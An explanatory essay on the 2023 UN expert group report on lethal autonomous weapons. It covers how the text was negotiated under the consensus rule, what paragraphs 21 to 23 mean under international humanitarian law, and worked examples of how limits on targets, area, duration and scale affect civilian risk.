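# The 2023 UN expert group report on autonomous weapons and the limits set by humanitarian law

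## The report and how its text was agreed

In May 2023 government delegations meeting in Geneva adopted a five-page report (CCW/GGE.1/2023/2) on autonomous weapons, which select targets and apply force without further human intervention once someone has activated them. UN diplomats call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. The report's conclusions fill little more than a page of the UN's official French edition, *Rapport du Groupe d'experts gouvernementaux sur les technologies émergentes* (2023). They cover what international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing the conduct of armed conflict, requires of states that develop or use such weapons.

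### The Convention and the Group

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 framework treaty. Its bans and restrictions are in five protocols that states join separately. These cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. States can add a protocol on a new kind of weapon without renegotiating the rest of the treaty, which is why those that want a ban on some autonomous weapons brought the matter to the CCW.

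By 2023, the CCW parties had been discussing autonomous weapons for ten years. Since 2017 they have done so mainly through a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Boulanin's *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*. Despite its name, the Group is made up of state delegations and is open to every CCW party, so it adopts positions negotiated by governments, not the findings of a scientific panel.

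The Group's rules require it to "conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus". There is no vote. A text passes when no participating party objects, so a single delegation can have a sentence removed or block the whole report. In 2022 the Group failed to agree on a scheme of prohibitions and restrictions. The 2023 report contains only sentences that every participating party, including Russia, Austria, the United States and Pakistan, was willing to let pass.

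### Autonomous weapons and the three rules on attacks

The best-known weapon of this general kind is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the United States Navy developed for use against incoming missiles and aircraft. More than twenty other states have since adopted it. Sari (2026), a professor of international law, notes that such guns date from the early 1980s and that armed forces have so far used them mostly against plainly military targets, in places with few civilians. The diplomatic argument is about what happens when the targets become harder to recognise and civilians are nearby.

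Someone who activates an autonomous weapon must judge its targets beforehand, without knowing exactly what it will strike, or when or where, whereas a soldier who fires a rifle judges one target at one moment. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), the humanitarian organisation that promotes respect for IHL, concludes that commanders must assess in advance the lawfulness of every strike the weapon might carry out, wherever and whenever it is active.

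Three rules of IHL govern that assessment.

- Distinction: attackers may aim only at combatants and other military objectives, so a weapon sent against vehicles may strike an army truck but not a school bus.
- Proportionality: attackers must hold back when the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate, so they may not destroy one parked supply truck if they expect dozens of deaths in the market beside it.
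- Precautions: those who plan and carry out an attack must take feasible steps to spare civilians, for example by striking an arms factory at night, after the workers have gone home.

### The 2023 mandate and the proposals

In November 2022 the CCW parties instructed the Group to "intensify the consideration of proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". The mandate, which the UN's disarmament office reproduces in full (UNODA 2023), mentions both the existing protocols and "other options" as models. It neither requires the Group to negotiate a treaty nor rules one out.

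Ambassador Flávio Soares Damico of Brazil chaired the two sessions, from 6 to 10 March and from 15 to 19 May, and held informal meetings before and between them. Eighty-eight CCW parties took part, including the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Ukraine. Egypt, which has signed but not ratified the CCW, also took part. Angola, Iran and Singapore attended as observers. The ICRC, the European Union, a UN research institute and two dozen non-governmental organisations also attended.

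States submitted six working papers. Most took the two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and limit the rest. States disagreed about which weapons to ban, and even more about whether the result should be legally binding.

Pakistan wanted a binding protocol. Its *Proposal for an international legal instrument on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2023) would forbid the development, deployment and use of any autonomous weapon that makes decisions on force without human control, or whose effects people cannot adequately predict, understand and explain. Other autonomous weapons could be used only against objects that are military by nature and only where no civilians are present, and humans would have to be able to interrupt them at every stage. Pakistan's diplomats also raised concerns beyond humanitarian law, warning of an arms race and of a lower threshold for starting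 wars, since a state that risks few of its own soldiers has less reason to hold back. They argued that national legal reviews of new weapons, which other states cannot verify, are useful but not sufficient.

Fourteen states put forward a draft Protocol VI, which would have been the CCW's sixth protocol. It followed *Draft Protocol VI* (2022) by Argentina and ten other states; Colombia, Palestine and Peru had since joined the sponsors. Austria and Palestine also submitted their own papers calling for new legal rules. Russia instead submitted a paper on the concepts that guide its armed forces in developing and using weapons with artificial intelligence.

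The United States and its partners took the opposite approach from Pakistan on legal form. Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States set out their *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), which Poland later co-sponsored, like a treaty, with seven numbered articles and three annexes. But the sponsors state in Article 7 that the articles "neither create, nor authorize derogation from, any legal obligation". They meant to spell out what distinction, proportionality and precautions already require of someone using an autonomous weapon. Pakistan would keep these weapons away from civilians altogether, while the seven states would have the commander weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, as for any other weapon.

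The Group also had the previous year's papers before it. *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023), a compilation by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), includes one of these papers by China and another by seven European states, among them France and Germany.

### From the Chair's draft to the adopted text

Damico tried to bring these positions together in a draft report, the UN's *Report of the 2023 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2023), circulated before the May session. The draft had eleven substantive paragraphs, compared with four in the adopted text. It proposed a description of the weapons in question, a prohibition, limits on design and use, and provisions on human intervention, accountability, legal review and risk. The limits on targets, duration, area and scale match the American-led draft articles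 almost word for word, which may help explain why they stayed in the adopted text when so much else was cut.

Fifty-two states backed the draft in a joint statement and others called it a minimum, according to *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* (2023), an account of the week by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots.

The cuts to the text began in open meetings, and Boulanin has used the UN's video recordings of them to trace who objected to what. For example, Damico had described the weapons as systems that, once activated, can "identify, select, track, and apply force to targets" without further human intervention. This was close to the working definition that most people in the debate already used, and it was meant to satisfy states such as India and Türkiye that wanted conceptual clarity. China found the wording unclear, and Russia replied that the Group had not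 discussed the question enough to put an answer in a report. The description was dropped, and the Group agreed only that any characterisation of these weapons should take account of how the technology may develop, so the report's conclusions apply to a class of weapons that the Group has not defined.

Throughout the rest of the draft, states disagreed more generally about whether the report should go beyond existing law. The United States, the United Kingdom, Russia and Israel opposed requirements such as that a system be explainable and traceable, arguing that IHL does not already contain them. Austria and Mexico answered that the CCW exists to develop the law, so the absence of a rule from existing IHL is no reason to leave it out. Both arguments are coherent, but the consensus rule favoured the first group, because a state that wants no more than existing law needs only to withhold its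 agreement. That group largely got its way on prohibition and control, and most of the draft's language on accountability was also removed.

The last stage took place in private. According to the campaign, the formal meeting closed at 6 p.m. on Thursday 18 May, and Damico then invited a select group of states to informal talks, which continued through Friday without a livestream or recording. The Chair resumed formal proceedings at 5.50 p.m. on Friday, ten minutes before the scheduled end. The film of that meeting fits this timing. UN Web TV's *10th Meeting, 2nd Session Group of Governmental Experts* (2023) lists it for 3 to 6 p.m., and the exchange about the next mandate that Boulanin cites comes two hours and 46 minutes in.

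With no formal time left, the delegations went back to informal talks, now with campaigners and the ICRC in the room. Russia asked for their removal. A wide range of states opposed this, but the Chair ruled that the campaigners and the ICRC had to leave. *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* (2023), by the British advocacy group Article 36, also lists the observer states and international organisations among those sent out. The talks ended at about one in the morning on Saturday 20 May, although the report gives Friday 19 May as the date of its adoption.

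Both of these accounts are angry in tone and come from organisations that lost their seats, but they agree on the main events. Neither the accounts nor the films of the meetings show who gave up what on the final night. Russia pressed for the closure and opposed much of the text, but China, India, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States had also raised objections on camera earlier in the week. Some common retellings nevertheless say that Russia gutted the draft behind closed doors.

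It is less clear why states with a veto agreed to any conclusions. According to Article 36, the sceptics conceded just enough to stop frustrated governments from taking the subject to another forum, as an empty report would have pushed them to do. This is conjecture about motives, but plausible, since several states had threatened such a move for years. The delegations also failed to agree on the Group's next mandate. Damico had suggested that it "develop, by consensus, a single set of measures", but the United States and a few others questioned the phrase. The Group left the decision to the CCW parties' meeting in November.

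### The adopted conclusions, paragraph by paragraph

- 16: The Group recalls the decisions of 2021 and 2022 that its work should continue.
- 17: It stresses the importance of its earlier conclusions and recalls the eleven Guiding Principles of 2019.
- 18: It recalls that warring parties do not have an unlimited choice of weapons, and names international law and relevant ethical considerations as guides for its further work.
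- 19: It introduces the conclusions that follow, without prejudice to its future work.
- 20: Any characterisation of these weapons should take account of possible future technology.
- 21: IHL continues to apply in full; states must not use weapons that they cannot use lawfully; control is needed in order to comply with the law.
- 22: States must meet their legal obligations throughout a weapon's life cycle and should, when necessary, limit its targets, duration, area and scale of operation and train its operators.
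- 23: States developing or adopting a new weapon are to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances, and the Group encourages them to share good practice voluntarily.

The two remaining paragraphs are procedural.

### What legal weight the report has

The report is not a treaty, so a state does not break the law merely by ignoring its advice to limit a weapon's area of operation. In *Autonomous weapons* (2023), a statement issued after the session, the ICRC described the outcome as "a structure of non-binding prohibitions and limitations" and judged that the prohibition "adds nothing to existing legal frameworks".

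Some sentences in the report nevertheless describe duties that already bind states. A state that uses a weapon in violation of the rule of distinction acts unlawfully, and would do so even if the Group had never met. The obligation comes from the Geneva Conventions and their protocols, the CCW's own protocols, and customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider themselves bound. It helps to check whether each "must" in the report rests on one of these sources. Where the verb is "should", as with the limits in paragraph 22, the report itself creates no duty, although existing law may require the same step in a particular case.

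The text is mainly valuable as a record. Eighty-eight states, including the main military powers and the strongest supporters of a ban, did not object to its statements that IHL applies in full to autonomous weapons and that compliance requires control. A government that later argued that its new weapon fell outside the existing rules would have to explain why it had not objected in 2023. The record is weaker evidence of agreement than a signature, because a delegation can join a consensus at one in the morning without liking every line. Acheson (2023), in *Time to Leave the CCW Chatbox*, saw little in the text beyond an instruction to obey existing law. Boulanin was somewhat more positive and found that the slim conclusions still reflected the spirit of the two-tier approach.

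It is harder to say whether the report can count as an agreement on how to read existing treaties. Under Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, anyone interpreting a treaty must take into account later agreements between its parties about its meaning, as well as later practice that establishes such agreement. The report's non-binding form does not rule this out. The International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists, concluded in 2018 that an interpretive agreement need not be binding, and that states can express one in a decision they adopt by consensus, provided they agree in substance on what the treaty means.

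That last condition is hard to meet here. The fullest treaty statement of the three rules on attacks is in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, India, Israel, Pakistan and Türkiye are not parties to it, and many of its more than 170 parties had no delegation in the Group, so the Group's agreement cannot settle what the Protocol means. The CCW is a better fit, but more than thirty of its parties were absent, and its main text leaves the general rules on attacks to other treaties and to custom, so it contains little for the conclusions to interpret. Silence from absent states can count as acceptance when circumstances call for a reaction, but the Group cited no treaty article that it claimed to be interpreting, defined no class of weapons, and twice reserved its future work.

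The report therefore probably does not qualify under Article 31(3) by itself. The most likely exception is the statement in paragraph 21(a) that IHL applies in full, which the CCW parties had already endorsed in 2019 and hardly anyone disputes. A court could still use the rest of the report in a weaker role, as a supplementary aid to interpretation under Article 32 or as evidence of what states take customary law to require.

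## Weapons that cannot be used lawfully, and the need for control

Paragraph 21 contains most of what the Group agreed about the law. Under 21(b), states must not use autonomous weapons that "are incapable of being used in compliance" with IHL. In 21(c), the Group concluded that control over autonomous weapons is "needed to uphold compliance with international law", including distinction, proportionality and precautions.

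Paragraph 21(a) states that IHL applies in full, which was never in doubt. Two months before the May session, the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2023) noted that the open questions were about how some IHL rules apply to autonomous weapons. Any progress therefore had to come from 21(b) and 21(c).

Paragraph 21(a) covers both development and use, but 21(b) covers only use. A state that designs, builds and stockpiles a weapon that nobody could lawfully fire does not go against 21(b) until someone fires it. After the session, the ICRC regretted this as a missed chance to stop the development of weapons that would be "unlawful by design".

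### Two readings of "incapable"

On a narrow reading, a weapon is incapable of lawful use only if nobody could use it lawfully anywhere, against any target. A broader reading also includes weapons that nobody could use lawfully in the circumstances at hand, such as on a particular street on a particular afternoon.

The narrow reading of 21(b) rules out almost no weapons, because nearly every weapon has at least one conceivable lawful use. Even a rocket too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city could lawfully be fired at an armoured division alone in a desert. The broad reading rules out far more, but attackers must already check that each attack complies with IHL, so 21(b) would only repeat that duty.

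Existing law contains rules of both types. Article 35 of Additional Protocol I forbids weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". This rule protects soldiers as well as civilians and concerns the harm a weapon does to the people it hits. A drone that selects its own targets and fires ordinary ammunition complies with the rule, as a rifle does, because autonomy affects who is hit and when, not the kind of wound. Article 51 forbids indiscriminate attacks, including attacks with a weapon that the attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects the attacker cannot limit as IHL requires. Like the broad reading, this rule applies to one attack at a time.

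Customary law also bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), an autonomous weapon falls outside this ban only if people can use it in compliance with IHL in all the normal or expected circumstances of its use. That standard is stricter than the narrow reading of 21(b). The inaccurate rocket would fail it if an army had bought it to fire at towns, even if the army could lawfully use it in a desert.

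The drafting history favours the narrow reading. In 2019 the Group agreed on a longer sentence, which Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States reproduced in an annex to their draft articles. It ruled out weapons that cause superfluous injury, weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, and weapons "otherwise incapable" of use in accordance with IHL. Every item in that list, including "incapable", describes the weapon itself rather than where it is used. The 2023 sentence keeps only the last item. The Group also left out the words "in the circumstances of their use", which were in the Chair's draft. Boulanin takes the 2023 sentence to mean that states should not use inherently unlawful weapons, and the ICRC thought it arguably misses weapons that are unlawful in some circumstances but not all.

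The broad reading has some support because paragraph 21(b) is about use, and every use happens in particular circumstances. The Group also did not use the phrase "under any circumstances", which the six states had included in Article 1 of their draft. The broad reading is therefore possible, but the narrow one has better support.

### Three cases

Paragraph 20 of the Chair's draft had proposed a different test, under which states must not deploy or use these weapons if their effects in attacks "cannot be anticipated and controlled" as IHL requires in the circumstances of their use. Three invented cases show how much the wording matters.

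In the first case, a navy releases an underwater drone that torpedoes anything with the sonar signature of an enemy military submarine, in a stretch of ocean with no other traffic. In the second, an army sends a similar system, which identifies enemy troop carriers by their shape, into a city full of delivery vans. In the third, a drone circles over farmland looking for tanks and updates its target profile with sensor data collected after launch, so an hour later nobody at headquarters can tell whether it is also targeting tractors.

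| Case | 21(b), narrow reading | 21(b), broad reading | Chair's draft, paragraph 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine hunter in empty ocean | Permits use | Permits use | Permits use |
| Vehicle hunter in a busy city | Does not apply | Forbids use | Forbids use |
| Drone that learns after launch, over farmland | Probably does not apply | Unclear | Forbids use |

The submarine-hunting drone is the easy case because its targets are military by nature, a merchant ship is unlikely to match the target profile, and the commander knows roughly what the drone will do.

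On the narrow reading, 21(b) does not prohibit the system in the city, because an army could use the same system lawfully on an empty plain. The attack is still unlawful under Article 51, whichever reading of 21(b) is right. In a nearly identical example, the ICRC says that activating a weapon against troop carriers is an indiscriminate attack where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger strikes.

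The learning drone is the case where the Chair's wording would have made a difference. On the narrow reading of 21(b), the drone's owner can again point to a desert containing only enemy armour, where the drone could not harm a civilian whatever it had learned. On the broad reading, the owner can argue that the drone did well in trials and will probably hit only tanks, and 21(b) contains no test for judging that argument. Under the Chair's draft, the question would have been whether the commander could anticipate and control the drone's effects over this farmland, and the commander could not. The draft would still have allowed the drone in the desert, so it was not a ban on weapons that learn. A determined government could also have argued that the words "as required by" IHL made the draft a restatement of existing law too, but the draft did at least name unforeseeable effects as a reason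 not to use a weapon.

States objected to the Chair's sentence for opposing reasons. Boulanin lists thirteen, including Germany, Pakistan and Sweden, that criticised the lack of any reference to ethics and human control. Ecuador, Austria and Cuba wanted to prohibit weapons that are not predictable, reliable, understandable, explainable and traceable. The United States opposed that addition, and Russia proposed deleting the whole sentence. Yet the American-led draft articles required developers to ensure that a weapon's effects "are capable of being anticipated and controlled", so the United States can hardly have objected to this phrase in principle. Neither Boulanin nor the campaigners report who insisted on removing it.

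### The charge of circularity

Article 36 called 21(b) a "circular formulation", and Stop Killer Robots called it "a meaningless tautology". Neither group set out the argument in full, but it goes roughly as follows.

1. A weapon is incapable of being used in compliance with IHL only if every use of it would violate IHL.
2. IHL already forbids every use that violates IHL.
3. So IHL already forbids everything that 21(b) forbids.
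4. Paragraph 21(b) names no feature by which anyone could recognise such a weapon.
5. So a government that believes its own weapons to be lawful can accept 21(b) and change nothing.

The broad reading does not rescue the sentence. If "every use" becomes "this use" in the first two steps, the conclusion is the same.

The third step is less damaging than it sounds, because repeating existing duties can be useful. Military manuals do it all the time to explain what a duty means for a pilot or a gunner. The American-led draft articles rest on this idea. Article 1 begins with a sentence much like 21(b), then adds specific prohibitions. Nobody may design an autonomous weapon to target civilians, to spread terror among them, or to conduct engagements that would "invariably" cause excessive civilian harm or would not be the responsibility of the weapon's commanders and operators. Developers should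 also test the weapon rigorously in the conditions they expect.

An engineer can check a design against that list, but the word "invariably" makes one clause very easy to satisfy. That clause would not prohibit a weapon that caused excessive harm in nine attacks out of ten. Only the requirement to anticipate and control effects would be likely to prohibit it.

This is a good defence of restating the law, but it does little to justify 21(b), because the Group adopted the general sentence without the details. The fourth step of the critics' argument therefore still holds.

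Acheson turns the charge of circularity against the governments that oppose new rules. They argue that existing law is sufficient, and that it does not inherently prohibit autonomous weapons because it does not mention them. Both claims can be true, since general rules often govern weapons that nobody had thought of when the rules were written. But together they let a government reject any specific ban as going beyond the law and any general ban as unnecessary.

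The ICRC agreed with the campaigners about the sentence but was more hopeful about the report. It thought the structure of prohibiting some weapons and limiting the rest "could form the basis for new international rules". Later drafting gives this view some support. The Group's *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft of elements for a possible instrument, keeps the "otherwise incapable" wording and adds a separate ban on use where effects cannot be "anticipated and limited".

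### What "control" leaves open

The Chair's draft was more concrete about control than 21(c). It required those responsible for using a weapon to be able, where feasible, to interrupt, disable or otherwise control it, as necessary to comply with IHL. The United States and the United Kingdom objected that this set a higher standard than IHL does for other weapons. This is fair, as nobody can call back an artillery shell. But a gunner chooses where to send the shell, while someone who activates an autonomous weapon does not choose the particular target. Being able to stop the weapon later partly makes up for that. After several revisions, the Group settled on the more abstract wording of 21(c), which leaves three things open.

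The 2023 report refers to control but does not specify that a human must have it. According to Boulanin, states gave up the word "human" before "control" to keep any explicit reference to control, which Austria deplored. The omission may matter less than it seems, because the Group concluded in 2019 that human judgement is essential for lawful use, and the 2023 report stresses the importance of the Group's earlier conclusions. Still, a government could now argue that software which keeps a weapon inside a set area is sufficient control.

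The timing of human control is also unsettled. A commander can exercise control before launch by choosing the type of target, the area and the hour, or an operator can exercise it after launch by watching the weapon on a screen with a stop button. Pakistan wanted humans to be able to interrupt the weapon at every stage. The American-led draft articles list monitoring only as one of the precautions that commanders may find feasible.

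Paragraph 21(c) also does not specify how much control is enough. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, 2024) warned the Group about "nominal" or "performative" human control and urged states to define the degree they require and to consider how to verify it. An operator who has two seconds to veto each strike nominally has control, and 21(c) gives no basis for objecting unless the strikes turn out to be unlawful.

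This is because the Group justified control as something states need in order to obey the law. A weapon that can comply with little supervision, such as the submarine hunter, therefore needs little control. Paragraph 21(c) does not support the view that it is wrong for a machine to kill a human being even when the killing is lawful. The ICRC nevertheless quoted it in a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General and argued that the principle should guide the drafting and interpretation of a treaty, even one that does not list human control as a requirement.

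### A class of weapons without a definition

The ICRC pointed out that paragraph 20, which the Group adopted in place of the Chair's description, leaves the scope of all the conclusions unsettled. The ICRC counts mines, some drones that circle in search of a target, and ship-defence guns such as the Phalanx as autonomous weapons, or as weapons with autonomous modes, because their sensors trigger the use of force after activation. Some governments have a much narrower category in mind. China's 2022 working paper describes unacceptable autonomous weapons as ones that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started. A government that thinks of autonomous weapons this way could accept all of paragraph 21 and still maintain that it has none.

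This hardly matters for paragraphs 21(a) and 21(b), since IHL governs every weapon, whatever it is called. It matters more for the need for control and for the limits on operation in paragraph 22, which the Group applied specifically to this class of weapons.

Caution about defining these weapons is reasonable, because a definition based on today's sensors and software might soon be out of date, and designers could build weapons that fall just outside it. The Chair's description avoided most of this problem because it depended on what a weapon does once activated, not on the technology inside.

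### What existing law already rules out, according to the ICRC

The ICRC's 2025 position paper, reissued with an executive summary in March 2026, is the fullest attempt to supply what 21(b) lacks. Some of its conclusions do not depend on autonomy. Biological and chemical weapons are illegal whether or not they select their own targets, and so is the use of lasers designed to blind people permanently.

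The ICRC's more important argument is that if users cannot understand, predict or explain what a weapon will do, they cannot direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects, and using it amounts to "blind firing". Such a weapon is indiscriminate by nature, and existing law forbids it. The ICRC applies this argument to opaque systems and, with more concern, to systems whose functioning changes after an attack has begun. It also includes complex swarms, whose members may together behave in ways that nobody programmed, so that a commander has only probabilities to rely on. It concludes that machine-learning weapons of this kind would "likely" be indiscriminate by nature.

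If this is right, 21(b) covers some weapons even on a fairly narrow reading, including the learning drone. Not every state would agree. Soldiers use many devices whose workings they could not explain, and they trust these devices because they have been tested. The American-led draft articles take this line, allowing a combatant to rely on an autonomous function in good faith and with due diligence, depending partly on its expected performance, the alternatives and the urgency of the situation. An opaque system that has performed reliably in realistic tests could meet that standard. The ICRC's argument is much stronger for weapons that learn after launch, because the system that strikes is no longer quite the one that engineers tested.

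The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not pose a significant risk of violations, though it does not claim that existing law bans all of them. Its concern is that a sensor may register much the same movement when a soldier lays down a rifle to surrender as when another raises one to fire, and that a wounded soldier can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds. Using swarms of such weapons with no ability to recognise surrender or injury could also breach the rule against fighting so as to leave no survivors.

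That is why the ICRC wants a treaty with two prohibitions. One would cover autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and would largely spell out what the ICRC believes the law already requires. The other would cover weapons designed or used to target humans directly, and would go further than existing law clearly does. The Group has not taken up the second proposal. When the Group met for its final session in August 2026, the ICRC (2026) was still asking states to add this prohibition to the draft.

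## Limits on targets, time, area and scale, with training and legal review

Few autonomous weapons are unlawful in every possible use, so paragraph 21(b), read narrowly, lets armed forces keep and use most of them. Whether a given attack is lawful then depends on what the weapon may strike, where, for how long and how often. Paragraph 22 covers those choices, and paragraph 23 covers a state's legal review of a weapon before adopting it.

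### "Must" and "should" in paragraph 22

Under paragraph 22 of the UN report, states must ensure that they meet their obligations under international law, and IHL in particular, throughout the life cycle of an autonomous weapon. The paragraph also advises states to take measures when necessary, including limiting the types of targets the weapon can engage, limiting the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation, and giving its operators appropriate training and instructions.

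The "must" refers to obligations that states already have. The requirement is still useful because it covers the weapon's whole life cycle, and so includes the engineers who design it as well as the officers who launch it, whereas 21(b) covers only use. "When necessary" applies to all three recommended steps, which is odd for training, since it is hard to think of a weapon whose operators need none.

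Summaries tend to omit these qualifications. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023), a news item from a digital-policy monitoring service, leaves out "when necessary" and states that training "must be given".

Article 36 called the limits the "only significant content agreed upon", but also "weakly formulated scraps". The limits had wide support before the Chair began drafting. *Convergences in state positions on human control* (2023), a survey by Automated Decision Research, the research team of Stop Killer Robots, found that all five working papers before the Group in March 2023 mentioned limits on duration and area. Russia's paper listed these limits among the means of keeping human control over a machine, and Russian delegates told the Group that such limits could make the weapons more predictable. Russia opposed much of the draft, so its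 support here probably helped the limits survive. Austria wanted to go further and prohibit any system whose users could not limit its duration, area and number of engagements.

### How each limit helps a commander

The user of an autonomous weapon approves a description of a target. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023) explains that these weapons work from preprogrammed target profiles and that the weapon's surroundings partly trigger the use of force. The limits in paragraph 22 reduce the number of possible outcomes so a commander can judge them beforehand.

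Limits on target types mainly help users comply with the principle of distinction. A tank is a military objective almost anywhere and at any hour. The ICRC contrasts this with a civilian vehicle requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front, which is a lawful target only while the army is using it that way. A commander who approves "tanks" as targets at noon can be fairly confident that anything fitting that description at three o'clock will still be a lawful target, but cannot have the same confidence about "trucks".

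Lawyers disagree about how narrow the type of target has to be. An attacker must direct a weapon at a "specific military objective". Bruun and colleagues report that some experts take this to include a class of targets, while others insist on one particular target. On the stricter view, limiting a weapon to a type of target would never be enough.

Limits on duration keep the commander's information current. A road that is empty at three in the morning may be full at eight, and destroying a bridge-laying vehicle matters much less once the enemy has crossed the river. The expected civilian harm and military advantage compared in a proportionality assessment can therefore both change while the weapon is still searching. Attackers must also do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack when they learn that the target is civilian. If nobody can recall the weapon, a short running time at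 least reduces the period in which they could learn this too late to stop the attack.

If the area in which a weapon operates is limited, the commander knows where to look for civilians. The draft articles from Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States list facts that commanders should consider when assessing proportionality, including the civilians present where and when the weapon will operate and the number of military targets it could encounter there. A commander cannot collect these facts for an unbounded area. The articles also mention moving the operation to another place or time as a possible precaution.

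"Scale" is the vaguest of the four terms, and the Group did not define it. It could mean the number of strikes, the number of weapons launched together, or both. The ICRC includes the number of engagements. The number of strikes matters for proportionality because each strike normally needs its own military advantage. The ICRC makes an exception for strikes that belong to one larger attack, such as several drones sent against the radars of a single air-defence system. This exception does not cover a weapon that spends a day hitting unrelated trucks. If the number of strikes is capped, a person must decide again before the weapon can continue past the cap.

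### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An army sends a drone to find and strike enemy supply trucks in a district with 5 civilian vehicles per square kilometre. The drone examines each vehicle once and has a 1% chance of mistaking a civilian vehicle for a military truck. The expected number of mistaken strikes is the density of civilian vehicles multiplied by the area and the error rate.

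For a search area of 4 square kilometres, the average number of mistaken strikes is 5 × 4 × 0.01 = 0.2. For 100 square kilometres, it is 5. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistaken strike rises from about 18% to more than 99%. They may well not be, since software that misidentifies one delivery van will probably misidentify every van of that model. The average would stay the same, but many missions would cause no mistaken strikes and a few would cause several.

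The example needs three more assumptions to cover the other limits. First, traffic moves, so the drone encounters a new set of vehicles every hour. Second, if the army restricts the drone to tanks, the error rate falls to 0.1%, because few civilian vehicles resemble tanks. Third, the larger area contains ten enemy trucks, which the drone always recognises.

| Mission | Civilian vehicles in view over the mission | Expected mistaken strikes |
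|---|---|---|
| 4 sq km for one hour | 20 | 0.2 |
| 100 sq km for one hour | 500 | 5 |
| 4 sq km for six hours | 120 | 1.2 |
| 100 sq km for one hour, tanks only | 500 | 0.5 |
| 100 sq km for one hour, at most three strikes | 500 or fewer | About 1 |

Extra time has the same effect as extra area. The drone would make as many mistakes in 25 hours over the small area as in one hour over the large one. The narrower target type reduces mistakes tenfold, but the drone no longer attacks the supply trucks that the army wanted to destroy.

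The cap guarantees that the drone hits no more than three civilian vehicles. Without it, the drone would make about 15 strikes over the large area, five of them on civilian vehicles. The cap does not make any single strike more accurate, so about a third of the strikes are still mistaken.

A smaller area has the same weakness if the commander chooses it at random, because it contains fewer enemy trucks as well as fewer civilians. The proportion of mistaken strikes falls only when the commander has good intelligence that the enemy is there. If all ten trucks are inside the 4 square kilometres, only about 2% of the strikes will be mistaken.

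No rule of IHL sets an acceptable number of mistakes. The ICRC's test is whether civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger strikes. Five expected mistakes would surely fail that test, but whether 0.2 would fail is open to argument. The American-led draft articles call for "adequate reliability" but also give no figure. They treat the weapon's performance as one of the facts a commander weighs in assessing proportionality.

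### What the Group kept from the Chair's draft

Paragraph 21 of the Chair's draft was longer and more technical than the text the Group adopted. The table compares that paragraph and the draft's separate provision on training with the adopted text.

| Subject | Chair's draft | Adopted paragraph 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | "Must", where appropriate | "Should", when necessary |
| Target types | "Control, limit, or otherwise affect" them | Limit them |
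| Duration, area and scale | The same, including through self-destruct, self-deactivation or similar mechanisms | Limit them, with no mention of mechanisms |
| Operators | Clear procedures for switching functions on and off; training on what the weapon can engage and what triggers it | Appropriate training and instructions |
| Qualities of the system | Sufficiently predictable, reliable, understandable, explainable and traceable | No provision |

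The change from "must" to "should" is smaller than it looks, because the draft required only "possible measures, where appropriate". The adopted wording is firmer in one respect, because it calls for limits on the types of targets a weapon engages. The draft also accepted measures that "otherwise affect" those types, which almost any design decision will do.

The loss of the self-destruct and deactivation mechanisms is more serious. A one-hour limit is only an instruction unless something in the weapon enforces it, and a drone that loses its radio link after 50 minutes may keep searching after the hour is up. The ICRC points out that a 1907 Hague convention already required certain naval mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts a weapon from its ban for its limited area effect only if the weapon contains fewer than ten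 explosive submunitions, each of which detects and engages a single target object and can both destroy and deactivate itself.

The American-led draft articles also gave such mechanisms as examples, so their sponsors probably found the idea acceptable. Boulanin's account of the debates does not identify who wanted them removed. They reappeared in the Group's later *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), which combined timely deactivation or self-destruction with a limit on the number of engagements. That text was provisional, and the Group ended its work in September 2026 with a final report that was "significantly watered down", according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

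The Group also dropped five qualities that the Chair wanted the system itself to have: predictability, reliability, understandability, explainability and traceability. Palestine's working paper, which Automated Decision Research quotes, explains most of them. A system is predictable if its users can reasonably anticipate how it will function, and reliable if it consistently performs as they expect. It is understandable and explainable if they know enough about how it works and what will trigger the use of force. Traceability, which the draft did not define, usually means that investigators can reconstruct afterwards what the system did and why.

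In the worked example, the commander can use the 1% figure only if the drone has these qualities. The calculation is worthless if engineers measured that figure on a test range and cannot tell how the drone will behave over unfamiliar roads.

Most delegations supported this requirement, according to the ICRC. Boulanin points out that two of its opponents, the United States and the United Kingdom, had already adopted principles of this kind for their own armed forces. The 2020 American list includes reliability and traceability. These policies make it difficult to argue that the standard is unworkable, though a state can consistently follow a practice while refusing to be bound by it.

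The Group kept only the training part of the draft's provisions on accountability and risk. Russia had objected that each state should decide such matters for itself and that no common standard was needed. The Group also cut advice on ethics reviews and on automation bias, the tendency of operators to trust a machine's output too readily.

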